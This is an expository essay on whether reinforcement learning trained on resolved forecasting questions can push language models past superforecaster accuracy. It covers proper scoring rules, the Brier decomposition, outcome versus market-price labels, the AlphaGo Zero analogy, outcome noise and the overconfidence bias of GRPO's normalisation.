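# Does reinforcement learning on forecasting stop at human expert performance?

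## What is being trained, and what would a human ceiling be?

Judgmental forecasting means weighing evidence to estimate the probability of future events, such as whether a ceasefire will hold until June or a prime minister will resign before the summer, usually because there is no long data series to extrapolate from. Some people are much better at this than others. In the last few years, researchers have begun training language models to do it with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned a high one. In outcome training, the reward depends on how well the model's probability matched what happened. The model does not learn by copying human forecasts, so it is unclear whether human skill limits its accuracy. A human ceiling is the claimed limit that a model trained this way cannot become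 more accurate than the best human forecasters.

### Questions and human yardsticks

A forecasting question names an event and a deadline precisely enough that someone can later settle it, usually with a yes or a no. For example, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) discusses the question of whether Bashar al-Assad would lose the presidency of Syria by the end of 2016. He did not, so the answer was no. Forecasters use "resolution" to mean both the answer and the moment it becomes known.

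*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a continuously updated benchmark with two kinds of question. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. Dataset questions come from applying a template to a public data series, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% on this month's figure. Each dataset question asks for a probability at eight dates between a week and ten years away. Market questions can stay open for months, and until they close, Karger and colleagues score a forecast against the previous day's crowd forecast. This is a sensible stopgap, but it means a forecast scores best by matching the crowd, and a forecaster who knew better than the crowd would look wrong until the question resolved.

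Researchers measure human skill on such questions in three ways. The median answer of an ordinary crowd is the least demanding standard. Karger and colleagues recruited 500 members of the public through Facebook advertisements and the survey site Prolific, gave each of them 20 questions, and took the median answer to each question, which typically drew about 49 answers.

Superforecasters are a stricter test. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, the team that won the forecasting tournaments funded by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research arm, between 2011 and 2015. Each year the project took the top 2% of its thousands of volunteers and put them in teams together. Mellers and colleagues report that they stayed accurate across hundreds of questions, year after year, whereas they should have slid back towards the average if their results had come from luck. For ForecastBench,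 39 superforecasters worked for nine days, first alone and then seeing one another's forecasts and reasons. The benchmark again uses the median forecast.

Prediction markets produce forecasts without a survey. People trade contracts that pay $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. A price of $0.30 implies a probability of about 30%, and anyone who thinks that is too low has a reason to buy.

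It is not obvious which of these is hardest to beat. In an experiment with more than 2,400 participants and 261 events, *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* found that market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of a polled crowd. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) then compared small elite crowds with larger ordinary ones, each in a market and in a team-based poll. The elite crowds were more accurate under both systems, and the market and poll were statistically tied. So who is forecasting seems to matter more than how their forecasts are combined. This doesn't show how superforecasters would compare with a busy real-money market, which I expect depends on how much trading a question attracts.

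All three yardsticks are aggregates. A median of eight superforecasters will usually beat one superforecaster because some of their errors cancel. A model could therefore outperform every individual human and still do worse than the group.

### Scoring a probability

The usual score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a scoring scheme that would not tempt forecasters to say something other than what they believed. For yes-or-no questions, the modern form of his score takes the stated probability p and the outcome y (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), and averages the squared difference over all questions:

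Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. (Brier's own version counts the "yes" and "no" sides separately, so its scores are twice as large.) In ForecastBench's first human comparison, in 2024, the superforecaster median scored 0.096, the public median 0.121, and the best language model of that time 0.122. Models have improved a good deal since.

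The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating her true probability. The proof takes one line. Suppose the event has probability q and the forecaster says p. With probability q she pays (1 − p)², and otherwise she pays p², so her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She can't change q(1 − q), so she can only shrink (p − q)², which is zero only when p = q. Scoring by the plain distance between p and y would reward overconfidence, though it looks just as reasonable. For an event with a 70% chance, the average penalty under that rule is 0.42 for a forecast of 70% and 0.30 for a forecast of 100%. A model trained on it would learn to round its forecasts to 0% or 100%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, reserve the term "strictly proper" for rules like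 Brier's, where only the honest forecast gets the best expected score.

Gneiting and Raftery also warn that scores are directly comparable only when the forecasters answered the same questions. Some events are much easier to predict than others, so a score of 0.15 on a hard set can reflect more skill than 0.10 on an easy one. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the ForecastBench results, therefore shows them on a difficulty-adjusted index from 0 to 100%, where higher is better and an uninformed guess scores 50%.

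### Calibration and discrimination

A Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell more likely events from less likely ones. Suppose 70% of a large set of questions resolve yes. A forecaster who says 70% every time scores 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A better-informed colleague sorts the questions into two equal piles and says 90% for each question in the first and 50% for each in the second. If 90% of the first pile and 50% of the second resolve yes, her score is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.17.

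Both are calibrated, because events happen as often as their stated probabilities imply. Only the colleague discriminates, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

A forecaster can also discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. Suppose he sorts the questions into the same two piles as she does but says 70% for the likelier pile and 30% for the other. He discriminates exactly as well as she does, but all his numbers are 20 points too low, so he scores 0.21, no better than the forecaster who cannot tell the questions apart.

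In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to pull the pieces apart. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, writes the result as

B = REL − RES + UNC.

To compute the terms, group the N forecasts by the probability stated. Group k contains nₖ forecasts that all said Pₖ, and the events in it happened with frequency fₖ. Write ō for the frequency over all the questions together. Then

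- REL = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − Pₖ)², the calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated forecaster
- RES = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − ō)², the discrimination, which has a minus sign in the formula because more of it is better
- UNC = ō(1 − ō), which depends on the questions and not on the forecaster

For the three imaginary forecasters this gives:

| Forecaster | REL | RES | UNC | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
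| Says 70% to everything | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Says 90% and 50% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Same piles, says 70% and 30% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Calibration is easier to fix than discrimination. Anyone who had the track record of the forecaster in the bottom row could add 20 points to each of his forecasts and score 0.17. Zhu and Ebert point out that a statistical correction to weather forecasts can in principle always fix calibration but cannot improve discrimination. To discriminate better, a forecaster has to be better informed. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) defines "better informed" mathematically and shows that it improves the discrimination term of proper scores in general, including Brier's. If training lowers a model's Brier score only by improving its calibration, the gain is useful, but it cannot put the model ahead of a forecaster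 who is already well calibrated and discriminates better.

UNC is the score of somebody who knows only the overall frequency. It isn't the unavoidable part of the error, since the colleague with the two piles has already scored below it. The irreducible uncertainty is the error that no forecaster could have removed with the information available at the time. Murphy's formula doesn't give that number, because nobody knows how large RES could have been.

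### How outcome training works

Training starts from a base model, a language model that can already read and reason. The researchers give it a question, along with some news or a search tool, and have it answer several times. Each answer, called a rollout, is a stretch of reasoning that ends in a probability, and the rollouts differ because the model samples its words partly at random. The researchers then wait for the question to resolve, or use one that has already resolved and hide the answer from the model. They score each rollout with the Brier score turned into a reward, −(p − y)², and adjust the model to make the better-scored rollouts more likely. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, did this with a 14-billion-parameter model and 10,000 questions from Polymarket. One of the methods they tried, Group Relative Policy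 Optimization (GRPO), compares each rollout's reward with the average for its question. Suppose four rollouts give 40%, 60%, 70% and 90%, and the event happens. The rewards are −0.36, −0.16, −0.09 and −0.01, which average −0.155, so the update makes the reasoning that led to 70% and 90% more likely. If the event had not happened, the update would have made the reasoning behind 40% and 60% more likely instead.

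*FutureWorld* (2026) trains an agent on open questions, over eight consecutive days in the run it reports. Waiting for outcomes is slow, but the agent cannot find the answers early because they do not exist yet. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) avoids the wait by training on 2,113 questions that had already resolved, but this risks leakage, meaning that information from after the forecast date reaches the model. To limit this risk, it uses only questions that postdate the base model's release. Its search tool never fetches prediction-market sites and drops results dated after the cutoff, and a second language model checks every remaining result. It also hides market prices during training so that the model cannot earn its reward by copying them.

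Some researchers do put human judgement into the reward. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, rewards the model mainly for matching the market price. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, describe this choice as trading variance for bias. The reward depends less on chance, but it also includes any mistakes the traders share.

### What "ceiling" could mean

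The prediction that models trained to forecast will stop at human level may be a claim about the training target. A model that learns to imitate human forecasts perfectly will score exactly as well as the humans it imitates, and one might expect every training method to have a similar limit. Whether training on outcomes has one depends on which forecast maximises the reward, which is mostly a mathematical question. A leaderboard on which models trail humans would not confirm the claim, because the models could be trailing for other reasons.

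A different claim is that training stops improving near human skill in practice, whatever the reward permits in principle. Testing this requires learning curves, and model scores from before and after training compared with human scores on the same questions. A run may stall because it ran out of good questions, because the base model was weak, or because the humans had information that the model lacked. I would call it a human ceiling only if runs kept stalling near the human level with different base models, more questions and better search. Similarly, a trained model that beats the superforecasters may owe most of that advantage to its base model rather than to the training.

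The claim may instead be about the events themselves, that they are too unpredictable for anyone to do much better than the best humans already do. Levy illustrates the problem with a die. The right probability that a fair die will show a six is 1/6, and a forecaster who gives that probability still has an expected Brier score of 5/36, or about 0.14, which no training can improve. If most geopolitical questions are as unpredictable as the die after superforecasters have used the available information, then a ceiling exists, but it applies to any forecaster, and humans were only the first to reach it. The relevant evidence would be an estimate of how much predictable structure the best current forecasts leave unused, which one could ask for even if language models had never existed.

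Each of these claims can be true or false independently of the others. Suppose superforecasters score 0.10 on some set of questions, and the floor, meaning the lowest expected score the available information allows, is 0.09. Even if the reward contained no human limit and the model learned well enough to pass every superforecaster, the gain would be at most 0.01, which is hard to detect on a few hundred questions. If the floor were 0.05, a training method that stalled at 0.10 would leave a possible gain of 0.05. The floor also depends on what the forecaster can see, so it is lower for someone with this morning's reports from the front than for someone with last month's headlines.

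## Does training on outcomes remove the limit set by human forecasts?

Training on outcomes removes the limit from the training target, because the forecast with the highest expected reward is the true probability given what the model can see, regardless of what humans think. But the difference from imitation is smaller than it seems, because a model that copies human forecasts can become more accurate than any of the people it copies.

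### Outcomes and prices as labels

A label is the number that training compares with the model's forecast p, and outcome training uses the outcome y as the label. Let x be everything the model sees when it forecasts, such as the question and some news articles. The probability of the event given x is q, which is how often the event happens among all cases that look the same to the model. The expected Brier loss is still (p − q)² + q(1 − q), so the best forecast is q. If every superforecaster says 80% and q is 60%, a model that agrees with them loses an average of 0.04 more per question than if it said 60%, and training pushes its forecast down towards 60%.

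Other proper scoring rules have the same optimum. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses a logarithmic score, which gives a reward of log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it doesn't. The expected reward is q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p). Its slope in p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q.

The information the model sees, x, can include human forecasts. If x includes the market price, the model could repeat that price and score exactly as well as the market. An ideal outcome-trained model would do at least that well, because its forecast, q, makes the best possible use of x. But q may be worse than the superforecasters' forecasts if they know something that is missing from x. Better search would remove that disadvantage, so it isn't a limit set by human forecasts.

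Now suppose the label is the market price m. The expected loss becomes

(p − μ)² + Var(m),

where μ is the average price, and Var(m) the variance of the price, among cases that look the same to the model. The best forecast under this reward is μ. Take a class of events that traders price at 70% and that happen 60% of the time. A model that has learnt the price perfectly says 70% and scores 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.49 = 0.25 on the real outcomes. A model that has learnt from outcomes says 60% and scores 0.24. More training on prices won't close this gap, because the first model has already reached its optimum.

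The gap is only 0.01, even though the traders are wrong by ten percentage points every time. For comparison, the scores of the superforecaster and public medians in ForecastBench's 2024 study differed by 0.025.

In the main experiment of his 2025 thesis, Levy used market prices as labels because he assumed that prices in busy markets approximate the true probability. He trained on the 512 Polymarket questions with the highest trading volume. If traders know everything the model sees and use it perfectly, the assumption holds, and prices average out to q. Price labels and outcome labels then have the same optimum, and prices are the better choice because they vary less, which makes learning faster. Xu et al. list reasons why prices may be inaccurate, including thin trading and herding, where traders follow one another instead of the evidence.

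The thesis also measures accuracy by closeness to the market price. A model that corrected the market's mistakes would have scored worse than one that repeated the price. This test can show that a small model has learnt a lot, but not that it has become more accurate than the market.

### Copying people without copying all their errors

Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and half of the forecasters say 45% while the other half say 75%. Each forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.24 + 0.15² = 0.2625. If a model trained only on these forecasts learns their average, it predicts 60% and has an expected score of 0.24, which is lower (better) than every forecaster's.

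This works because the errors are independent. If everyone also shares an error b, and individual errors have a standard deviation of s, one forecaster's expected score is q(1 − q) + b² + s². Averaging n forecasters shrinks s² to s²/n and leaves b² alone. With q at 60% and s at 15 points:

| Who forecasts | No shared error | Everyone 10 points too high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One forecaster | 0.2625 | 0.2725 |
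| Average of 8 | 0.2428 | 0.2528 |
| Average of very many | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The bottom right cell is the price-trained model again. Traders' random errors have cancelled, and the mistake they share is still there.

The human benchmarks are also aggregates, so they already include most of this gain. A model trained on individual superforecasters' answers might beat each of them, but in this example it would beat the average of eight by only about 0.003.

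Language models trained to imitate people learn the whole distribution of human answers, so a model that has copied the forecasters above perfectly will output 45% half the time and 75% the other half. Its expected score is 0.2625, the same as theirs. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove more generally in *Transcendence* that if a model reproduces the mixture of its experts' answers, its expected reward is the average of their rewards, which can't exceed the best expert's.

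Zhang and colleagues get a better answer from the mixture by using low-temperature sampling, which makes the model pick its most probable answer nearly every time. In effect, the model plays the move that would win a vote among the experts. They tested this by training 50-million-parameter models on the written moves of online chess games, with no reward for winning. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, and others had limits of 1300 and 1500. At very low temperature, the 1000 and 1300 models both played at about 1500. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, which fits the idea that weak players make reasonable moves until they blunder, and blunder in different places.

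The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the games were not varied enough, and they found less variety in that dataset's moves. A 1000-rated player may be roughly a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but random mistakes don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. Superforecasters could resemble the 1500-rated players in this respect. They read much the same news, and in ForecastBench they saw one another's reasons, so their remaining errors are probably more alike than the public's.

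Voting also suits chess moves better than probabilities. If forecasters are split evenly between 45% and 75%, lowering the temperature only pushes the model toward one of those two answers. Averaging several sampled forecasts would give roughly 60%.

Experts can also complement one another by knowing different subjects. Suppose one forecaster understands elections, another understands epidemics, and every event in both fields has a true chance of 90%. Each says 90% in her own field and 50% in the other. On an even mix of questions, each forecaster's expected squared error is 0.08 higher than necessary. Averaging their forecasts gives 70% on every question and reduces the excess to 0.04. Listening to the right forecaster each time would remove it. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this skill selection, and distinguishes it from denoising, where errors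 cancel, and from skill generalization, where a model handles cases that none of its sources could. Outcomes give the model a direct way to find out which forecaster to believe on which subject, which imitation alone does not.

Zhang and colleagues claim that models can remove human errors, and they say they have no evidence of models finding solutions that a human expert could not devise. So the accuracy of the best individual is not a strict limit on imitation, but errors that humans share are a serious obstacle to exceeding it. Outcome labels remove those errors from the training target.

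### A mixed case from 2024

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used both outcomes and human forecasts to choose training data. Its system searched for news and wrote forecasts on questions from five forecasting platforms. For each question and date, it produced 16 candidates, using two sets of articles, four prompts and two models. The researchers kept a candidate only if its Brier score was lower than that of the crowd's forecast. They worried that this would make the model overconfident, so they discarded any candidate more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's forecast and averaged the rest with it. Of 73,632 candidates, 13,253 remained, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on the most recent 6,000.

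A forecast beats the crowd on a single question whenever it is closer to the outcome, so these nearby candidates win if they happen to fall on the same side of the crowd's forecast as the outcome. Suppose the crowd says 70%, the true chance is 60%, and the system produces equal numbers of candidates at 60% and 80%. When the event happens, the system keeps the 80% candidates and averages them with the crowd's forecast to get 75%. When it doesn't, the system keeps the 60% candidates and gets 65%. The average training target is 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 65 = 71%. A model that learnt this average would be eleven points too high, compared with ten for the crowd.

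An outcome reward applied to the same candidates would favour 60%, which has an expected loss of 0.24, compared with 0.28 for 80%. The selection rule goes wrong because it ignores how much a forecast won or lost by. It could do better with other candidates. For example, if they were all 60%, the target would be 65%. But the rule doesn't reliably lead to q, and its targets are never more than 7.5 points from the crowd's forecast.

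The complete system scored 0.179 on 914 test questions, against 0.149 for the crowd (lower is better). Without the fine-tuned model it scored 0.186, so the training helped a little. The remaining gap is weak evidence about outcome training, because of the selection rule and because the underlying models were much weaker than today's. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues drop the comparison with the crowd and reward each sampled forecast by its own score.

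### Levy's argument for a superhuman forecaster

Levy has since moved from price labels to outcomes. He makes the general case in a 2026 essay, *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster*, which starts with how language models became good at mathematics and programming. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of human text, brought them to roughly human level by imitation. Reinforcement learning then took them to expert level and beyond. A model can attempt a problem many times, and an automatic checker can identify the attempts that work, even if no person would have thought of them.

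Most questions have no such checker. Developers can reward a model for giving the expert consensus or for pleasing the user, but the model can't learn from either reward where the consensus is wrong. Forecasting questions do eventually get checked, by whether the event happens. Levy concludes that reinforcement learning should be able to take forecasting past human level as well.

Bad luck often gives a good forecast a bad score. Levy answers that pretraining has the same problem. A model may predict the next word sensibly and still score badly because the writer made a typo, yet it learns because training averages over many updates and makes them smaller as it goes on. This is a good reply to the claim that random labels make learning impossible. It is less reassuring about how much data learning requires, since a pretraining run averages over vastly more words than there are resolved forecasting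 questions.

Rewarding correct answers also works better in mathematics than in forecasting, because a model that guesses the answer to a hard calculation will almost always be wrong. On a yes-or-no forecast, a model that says 99% without thinking gets nearly the full reward every time the event happens. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, call this the simple reward structure problem. A proper score still penalises the habit on average, but the score on any one question doesn't show whether the model reasoned well or made a lucky guess. Lee and colleagues suggest adding rewards for subquestions. They still favour large-scale training, which they argue could bring models close to superforecaster level.

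*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) makes Levy's claim more cautiously. It notes that models can read across thousands of topics and update quickly, and suggests that they may one day identify possibilities that humans miss.

Levy has shown that the label does not limit a model to human-level performance. To justify the "will" in his title, he would also have to show that training on the questions that exist gets a model close to q, and that q is clearly more accurate than superforecasters' existing forecasts. He reports that his own runs were still improving but had not beaten the best existing systems, which rely on elaborate search and combine forecasts from several models.

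### How far the comparison with Go holds

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, is the best-known example of a program that improved by giving up human labels. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues warn that human expert data "may impose a ceiling" on systems that learn to replicate it. Their program started from random moves and played against itself. It searched through possible continuations before each move, and the rules of Go determined who won each game. The network then learnt to predict both the winner and the moves the search favoured.

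After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same architecture to predict human experts' moves. It predicted them more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. Predicting experts' moves more accurately therefore didn't mean playing better. This much carries over to forecasting, where the best imitation of a superforecaster need not be the best forecast.

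But AlphaGo Zero had a perfect simulator as well as a training label that didn't depend on human opinion. The rules of Go determine exactly what position follows each move, so the program could search ahead and find better moves than its network could suggest alone. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, the final network was rated 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. The network could learn from the moves found by search, and the next search would then start from a better network.

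Nobody has a simulator like that for elections or wars. A forecasting model can produce several forecasts and combine them, but this is a much weaker way to improve. When Turtel and colleagues took the median of seven forecasts from their untrained model, its Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.239 on questions from Metaculus. On questions the researchers had generated, the score got slightly worse, from 0.243 to 0.248.

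Self-play also gave AlphaGo Zero an opponent that was always about as strong as it was. Forecasting questions don't get harder as the model improves, so someone has to find questions difficult enough to teach it anything. A person or an automated system then has to determine the correct answers.

The biggest difference from Go is that real events can't be replayed. If a program plays on from the same Go position a thousand times and wins 60% of the games, the standard error of that estimate is about 1.5 percentage points. A model can forecast a thousand times whether a ceasefire will hold until June, but every forecast will be scored against the same outcome. To learn that 60% was the right forecast, the model has to generalise from similar events, and it may misjudge which events are similar. *Future-as-Label* uses 5,120 training examples, roughly a thousandth of the number of games in AlphaGo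 Zero's three-day run.

Lee and colleagues propose generating counterfactual events to make up for the shortage of usable history. These might help a model practise, but an invented event has no real outcome. Its label depends on the beliefs of the person or model that invented it, so shared errors could return.

The comparison with Go is too pessimistic in one respect. AlphaGo Zero needed millions of games partly because it began with no knowledge beyond the rules. A language model starts with most of what people have written about politics, war and economics. A superforecaster doesn't need millions of resolved questions to become good, and a model with this much knowledge may not either.

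### What remains human

An outcome-trained model still depends on people for its pretraining text, its news and many of its questions. Earlier versions of AlphaGo suggest that this dependence needn't limit it to human-level performance. The version that beat Lee Sedol began by imitating expert moves and then improved through self-play. AlphaGo Master also used human data and beat leading professionals 60–0 online. It later lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human data. Using human data may have weakened Master's play, although the match result alone doesn't establish the cause.

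Pretraining text affects which forecasts the model tries. Suppose human commentary has led the model to overestimate some risk, so that its rollouts range from 65% to 80% when the true chance is 60%. The 65% rollouts will score best on average, so training will make them more common, and later rollouts can then go lower. The inherited error slows learning but doesn't determine the final forecast. A line of reasoning that the model never produces is harder to learn, because GRPO can only reinforce what appears in the rollouts.

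Biased news is a smaller problem than missing news. Suppose journalists call a government's collapse "imminent", and the governments they describe this way collapse 30% of the time. A model trained on outcomes can learn to read "imminent" as a 30% chance. But if no journalist reports that two ministers have secretly agreed to resign, the model can't take that into account. This limits its accuracy, but it also limits human forecasters who rely on the same newspapers.

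People who write questions decide what the model practises on. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) takes some of its training questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. A language model writes the rest from about 800 web sources, with deadlines three to seven days ahead. A narrow set of questions may leave the model weak on other topics, but the questions contain no human probability for it to copy.

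Judgement can still enter the reward in other ways, though. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* also uses a second language model to grade stretches of the forecaster's work against a rubric. The grading model is given the work and the beliefs carried over from earlier steps, but not the outcome. If it scores reasoning that sounds careful higher than reasoning that leads to accurate probabilities, the forecast that earns the most reward may no longer be q.

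Mistakes in settling questions can also shift the training target. *Future-as-Label* uses a language model with access to later news to decide what happened, and discards cases the model can't resolve with high confidence. The paper describes the remaining errors as noise, but even random errors don't average out completely. If 5% of answers are flipped and an event has a 90% chance, the label will be "yes" 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% of the time, so the model will learn to forecast 86%. This adds only 0.0016 to the Brier score, and the error doesn't depend on how well humans forecast. More training on the same labels won't remove it, but checking the answers more carefully will.

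## How does a model learn from outcomes that are partly chance?

On a single question, the worse of two forecasts often scores better. The better forecast has a reliably better average score only over many questions, and the closer the two are, the more questions it takes. Chance therefore slows training on outcomes, especially once a model is nearly right, but it doesn't create a limit at human level. The standard version of GRPO also turns this noise into a consistent bias towards overconfidence, so some early failures of outcome training are hard to interpret.

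### Why the better forecast often loses

Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and two rollouts forecast 60% and 70%. If the event happens, their squared-error penalties are 0.16 and 0.09, so the 70% forecast's penalty is lower by 0.07. If it doesn't, the penalties are 0.36 and 0.49, so the 60% forecast's penalty is lower by 0.13. The 70% forecast therefore gets the lower penalty on 60% of such questions, but the 60% forecast has the lower penalty on average, by 0.4 × 0.13 − 0.6 × 0.07 = 0.01.

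A training method can benefit from this only if it accounts for how much each forecast won by. If it just counted wins, it would reward 70% over 60%, then 80% over 70%, and end up at 100%.

The slope of the reward shows the same thing. For the reward −(p − y)², the slope in p is 2(y − p). At a forecast of 70%, each event that happens pushes the forecast up with a strength of 0.6, and each one that doesn't pushes it down with a strength of 1.4. If 60% of events happen, the average push is 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 1.4 = −0.2, which correctly lowers the forecast. At a forecast of 61%, the average push is only −0.02, while the individual pushes are 0.78 up and 1.22 down. The signal, which is the average push, shrinks as the model approaches the right answer, while the noise stays about the same size.

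### How many questions it takes

Compare a forecast of q, the true probability, with a forecast of q + d. On one question, the second forecast's extra penalty is

(q + d − y)² − (q − y)² = d² + 2d(q − y).

The outcome y averages q, so the extra penalty averages d². The standard deviation of y is √(q(1 − q)), so the extra penalty has a standard deviation of 2d√(q(1 − q)). Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average is this number divided by √n. The better forecast's lead reaches two standard errors when

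d² = 4d√(q(1 − q)/n), which gives n = 16q(1 − q)/d².

For events with a true probability of 60%:

| Error in the worse forecast | Average score lost per question | Questions needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 points | 0.04 | 96 |
| 10 points | 0.01 | 384 |
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 1,536 |
| 1 point | 0.0001 | 38,400 |

Even with this many questions, the worse forecast will score better by luck about 2% of the time. Nearly certain events are less noisy, so detecting a 5-point error takes about 300 questions when the true probability is 95%.

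A 1-point error takes a hundred times as many questions to detect as a 10-point error, and correcting it improves the score by a hundredth as much. A training run should therefore improve quickly at first and then much more slowly. The slowdown depends on how far the model's forecasts are from q, not on how well humans forecast, so a curve that flattens near the superforecasters' score is not by itself evidence of a human ceiling. If superforecasters share a 10-point error on some type of event, a few hundred questions of that type are enough to reveal it. If they are already within a point or two of q, it could take tens of thousands of questions to show that a model is better, and the improvement would hardly matter.

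These figures are for independent questions on which the forecaster makes the same error. With 10,000 such questions, a researcher can detect an error of about 2 points. If the questions instead fall into 100 equal types and the model makes a different error on each type, each error affects only 100 questions, and the smallest detectable error rises to about 20 points. Twenty questions about one election may provide little more information than one, because they all depend on the same result.

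In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) helped their model learn more from each outcome by having it forecast the same event on several dates. They trained on 1,028 events, using either one forecast date per event or about four. The extra dates improved the Brier score from 0.668 to 0.626. (Their score adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, so it isn't comparable with scores on yes-or-no questions.) The gain was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. The extra dates let the model practise on the same event with more and less information, but they don't supply independent outcomes.

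The formula bounds how many questions it takes to tell two forecasts apart, which is a different task from training. Detecting only that events happen less often than the model predicts takes a quarter as many questions, 4q(1 − q)/d². Training updates also don't have to pass a significance test, because many small updates can together move the model in the right direction even if each is mostly noise. A lesson such as "governments usually miss their deadlines" can also improve forecasts on many types of event.

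Training is also harder than the formula implies. The comparison starts with two given forecasts, whereas training has to identify what in the model's reasoning led to the better one. The only feedback on a rollout of perhaps a thousand words is a single number.

Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post by the forecasting company Mantic, describes updating a model on 64 questions at a time. If all 64 events had a true probability of 60%, the share that happened could easily fall anywhere from 48% to 72%. One update could therefore provide little evidence of an error smaller than 12 percentage points in the model's forecasts. Larger batches should average out more of the luck, but Mantic found that they tended to destabilise training.

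### GRPO step by step

GRPO scores a group of rollouts on the same question against one outcome. Turtel and colleagues used four rollouts per question, Mantic eight and Levy usually sixteen. The standard version then turns the rewards into an update:

1. It subtracts the group's average from each rollout's reward r and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage, A = (r − mean)/SD.
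2. The update makes every word in a rollout with a positive advantage more likely, and every word in a rollout with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage.
3. Two brakes limit the change. Clipping removes the incentive to move a word's probability far in one update, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting away from a reference copy.

More rollouts on a question help show which lines of reasoning lead to which forecasts. They don't average out the luck in the outcome, because every rollout is scored against that same outcome.

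Dividing by the standard deviation made sense in mathematics, for which GRPO's developers designed it. Suppose a model attempts a hard problem 32 times and gets it right once. Subtracting the average gives the correct attempt an advantage of 0.97, and dividing by the standard deviation raises this to about 5.6. The model learns a lot from a rare success, which is sensible because the success is real. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) argues that the division helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together. In its experiments, removing the division improved results with noisy rewards and made little difference with noise-free ones.

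### How the division breaks a proper scoring rule

Take an event with a true probability of 90%, and two rollouts that forecast 90% and 100%:

| Outcome | Chance | Reward for 90% | Reward for 100% | Advantage of 90% | Advantage of 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Happens | 0.9 | −0.01 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Doesn't happen | 0.1 | −0.81 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.8 | +0.8 |

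The raw reward favours the honest forecast by 0.01. After the division, the average advantage strongly favours 100%.

With two rollouts, the standard deviation is always half the difference between the rewards, so the advantages are always +1 and −1. As *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, this keeps only the sign of the difference. GRPO therefore favours the forecast that wins more often, regardless of the margins. The higher forecast wins whenever the event happens, so training pushes the model towards 100% on anything more likely than not, and towards 0% on everything else.

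Larger groups keep more information, but dividing rewards by their standard deviation still weakens the updates from outcomes that penalize overconfidence. If rollouts cluster around 90%, their rewards are similar when the event happens and very different when it doesn't, so the division shrinks the update more in the second case. Ye and colleagues show that, in a large group, the update acts as if each outcome's probability had been divided by the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome, and the results rescaled to add up to one.

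For the Brier reward and rollouts that are close together, their formula simplifies so that the target odds equal the true odds multiplied by the model's current odds. Training therefore moves a model away from the right answer even if it starts there. If the true probability is 90% and the model already forecasts 90%, the odds are 9 to 1 in both cases, so the target is 81 to 1, or 98.8%. By the time the model reaches 98.8%, the target has moved to 99.9%.

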